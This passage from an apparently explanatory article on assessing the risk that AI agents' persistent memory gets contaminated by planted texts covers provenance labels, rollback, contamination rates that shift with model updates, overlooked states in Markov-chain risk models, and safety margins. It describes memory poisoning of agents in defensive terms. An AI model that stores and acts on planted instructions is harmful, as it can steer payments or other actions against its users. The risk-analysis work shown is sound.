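Traceable memory records where each entry came from. Microsoft recommends labelling every entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version, and logging every operation. When operators discover a malicious document, they can use the labels to identify the entries that came from it. The labels can also simplify risk models. A model of payment risk can leave out entries from unverified sources if software prevents those entries from influencing payments. The logs take up storage and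 may conflict with the privacy principle of keeping as little data as possible, and safety checks at retrieval slow the agent down.

Labels are useful only if they survive when the agent summarises or combines entries. Ding and colleagues include this among five conditions that always-on agents should satisfy. Two others are that deletion reaches everything derived from the deleted item, and that information does not spread beyond the users and tasks it was meant for. They call rollback, which undoes a bad entry and its effects, the rarest capability in the literature they surveyed. Most developers who want an easily modelled memory would therefore probably have to build some of these features themselves.

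### Probabilities that depend on the agent

More computing power does not help if the probabilities in the risk model are out of date. A valve's failure rate depends on wear and maintenance, but the rate at which an agent's memory becomes contaminated depends partly on what the agent writes to it, which can change suddenly when a provider updates the underlying AI model.

Suppose an agent encounters a planted text in one episode in 2,000 and everything else is as in the running example. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of memories about actions and GPT-5.4 stored 97%. At those rates, the chance of harm in 1,000 episodes from a clean start is about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for GPT-5.4.

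An operator may not have time to measure the new rate before it changes again. A fleet that completes 1,000 episodes a day would have about six contaminations in 60 days at the rate in the running example. Even if the operator found all six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4 to 2.2 times the estimate. If the provider updated the model every two months, the operator would have to start measuring again after each update.

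The new model also inherits the old model's notes and may interpret them differently, so a tester has to run it with those notes as well as with its own. Labels that record which model version wrote each note would help the tester find both kinds.

### States that nobody listed

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of staying in a state and of moving to each of the others add up to 1. If the assessor leaves out a state, the chain implicitly gives it a probability of zero. The nuclear benchmark, for example, left out software design errors, and the researchers cautioned that its results might therefore not reflect the full risk. Dividing the 3,000 states more finely would not have added these errors.

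Suppose a chain gives a one in 100,000 chance of harm over an agent's next 1,000 episodes. If there is a 1% chance that the assessor has overlooked a route to harm, and that route would cause harm 10% of the time, the overall chance is at least 0.1%, 100 times the calculated figure. Calculating the risk from the known routes more precisely would make almost no difference to the overall chance.

Assessors can add a state to the model for unexplained problems and estimate how often it occurs. If an operator inspects 10,000 episodes and can explain every change in stored state, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% per episode on the rate of unexplained changes, provided the episodes are independent. The bound covers only changes that the operator would notice. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend allowing an ample buffer in the assessed risk for such unknown unknowns, but no formula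 can determine its size.

Simulation can find some of the missing states. When the Brookhaven analysts simulated their controller's software, they found two kinds of scenario that the plant's hazard analysis had missed, both pointing to potential weaknesses in the design. Testers might find similar scenarios by running an agent through long and varied histories.

### Wide margins or explicit dynamics

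Supporters of simple models can point out that operators rarely have the data for more detailed ones. An operator who has observed ten contaminations cannot estimate thousands of transition probabilities, and a detailed model built on guesses may look more reliable than it is. A simple bound is easy for outsiders to check and quick to recalculate after a model update. If an operator would still accept the risk after tripling the 9.5% bound from the running example to allow for overlooked routes, a more detailed model is unlikely to change the decision. The nuclear benchmark also supports using simple models, because three failures accounted for nearly all of the calculated chance of low water.

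The case for modelling the dynamics explicitly is that a margin helps only if it is larger than the error, and the assessor may not know the size of the error without a model of how risk develops. In the earlier example of 3,000 tests with an empty memory, the apparent upper bound was 0.001 but the long-run rate without clearing was 0.1, so even a tenfold margin would have been far too small. Wide margins can also lead the assessor to choose the wrong safeguard. A bound that counts every contamination as a harm does not fall when clearing is faster, although clearing prevents about 97% of the harm in the example with an annual trigger.

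A model with explicit dynamics does not need thousands of states. The chain in the running example has only three probabilities, and even when their values are uncertain, it can show that a test misses the main source of risk. An assessor can therefore use such a chain to decide what to measure and which safeguards to compare, then set a limit on use with a cautious bound. Adding a state is worthwhile if it could change one of those decisions and the operator can collect the data to estimate its probabilities.
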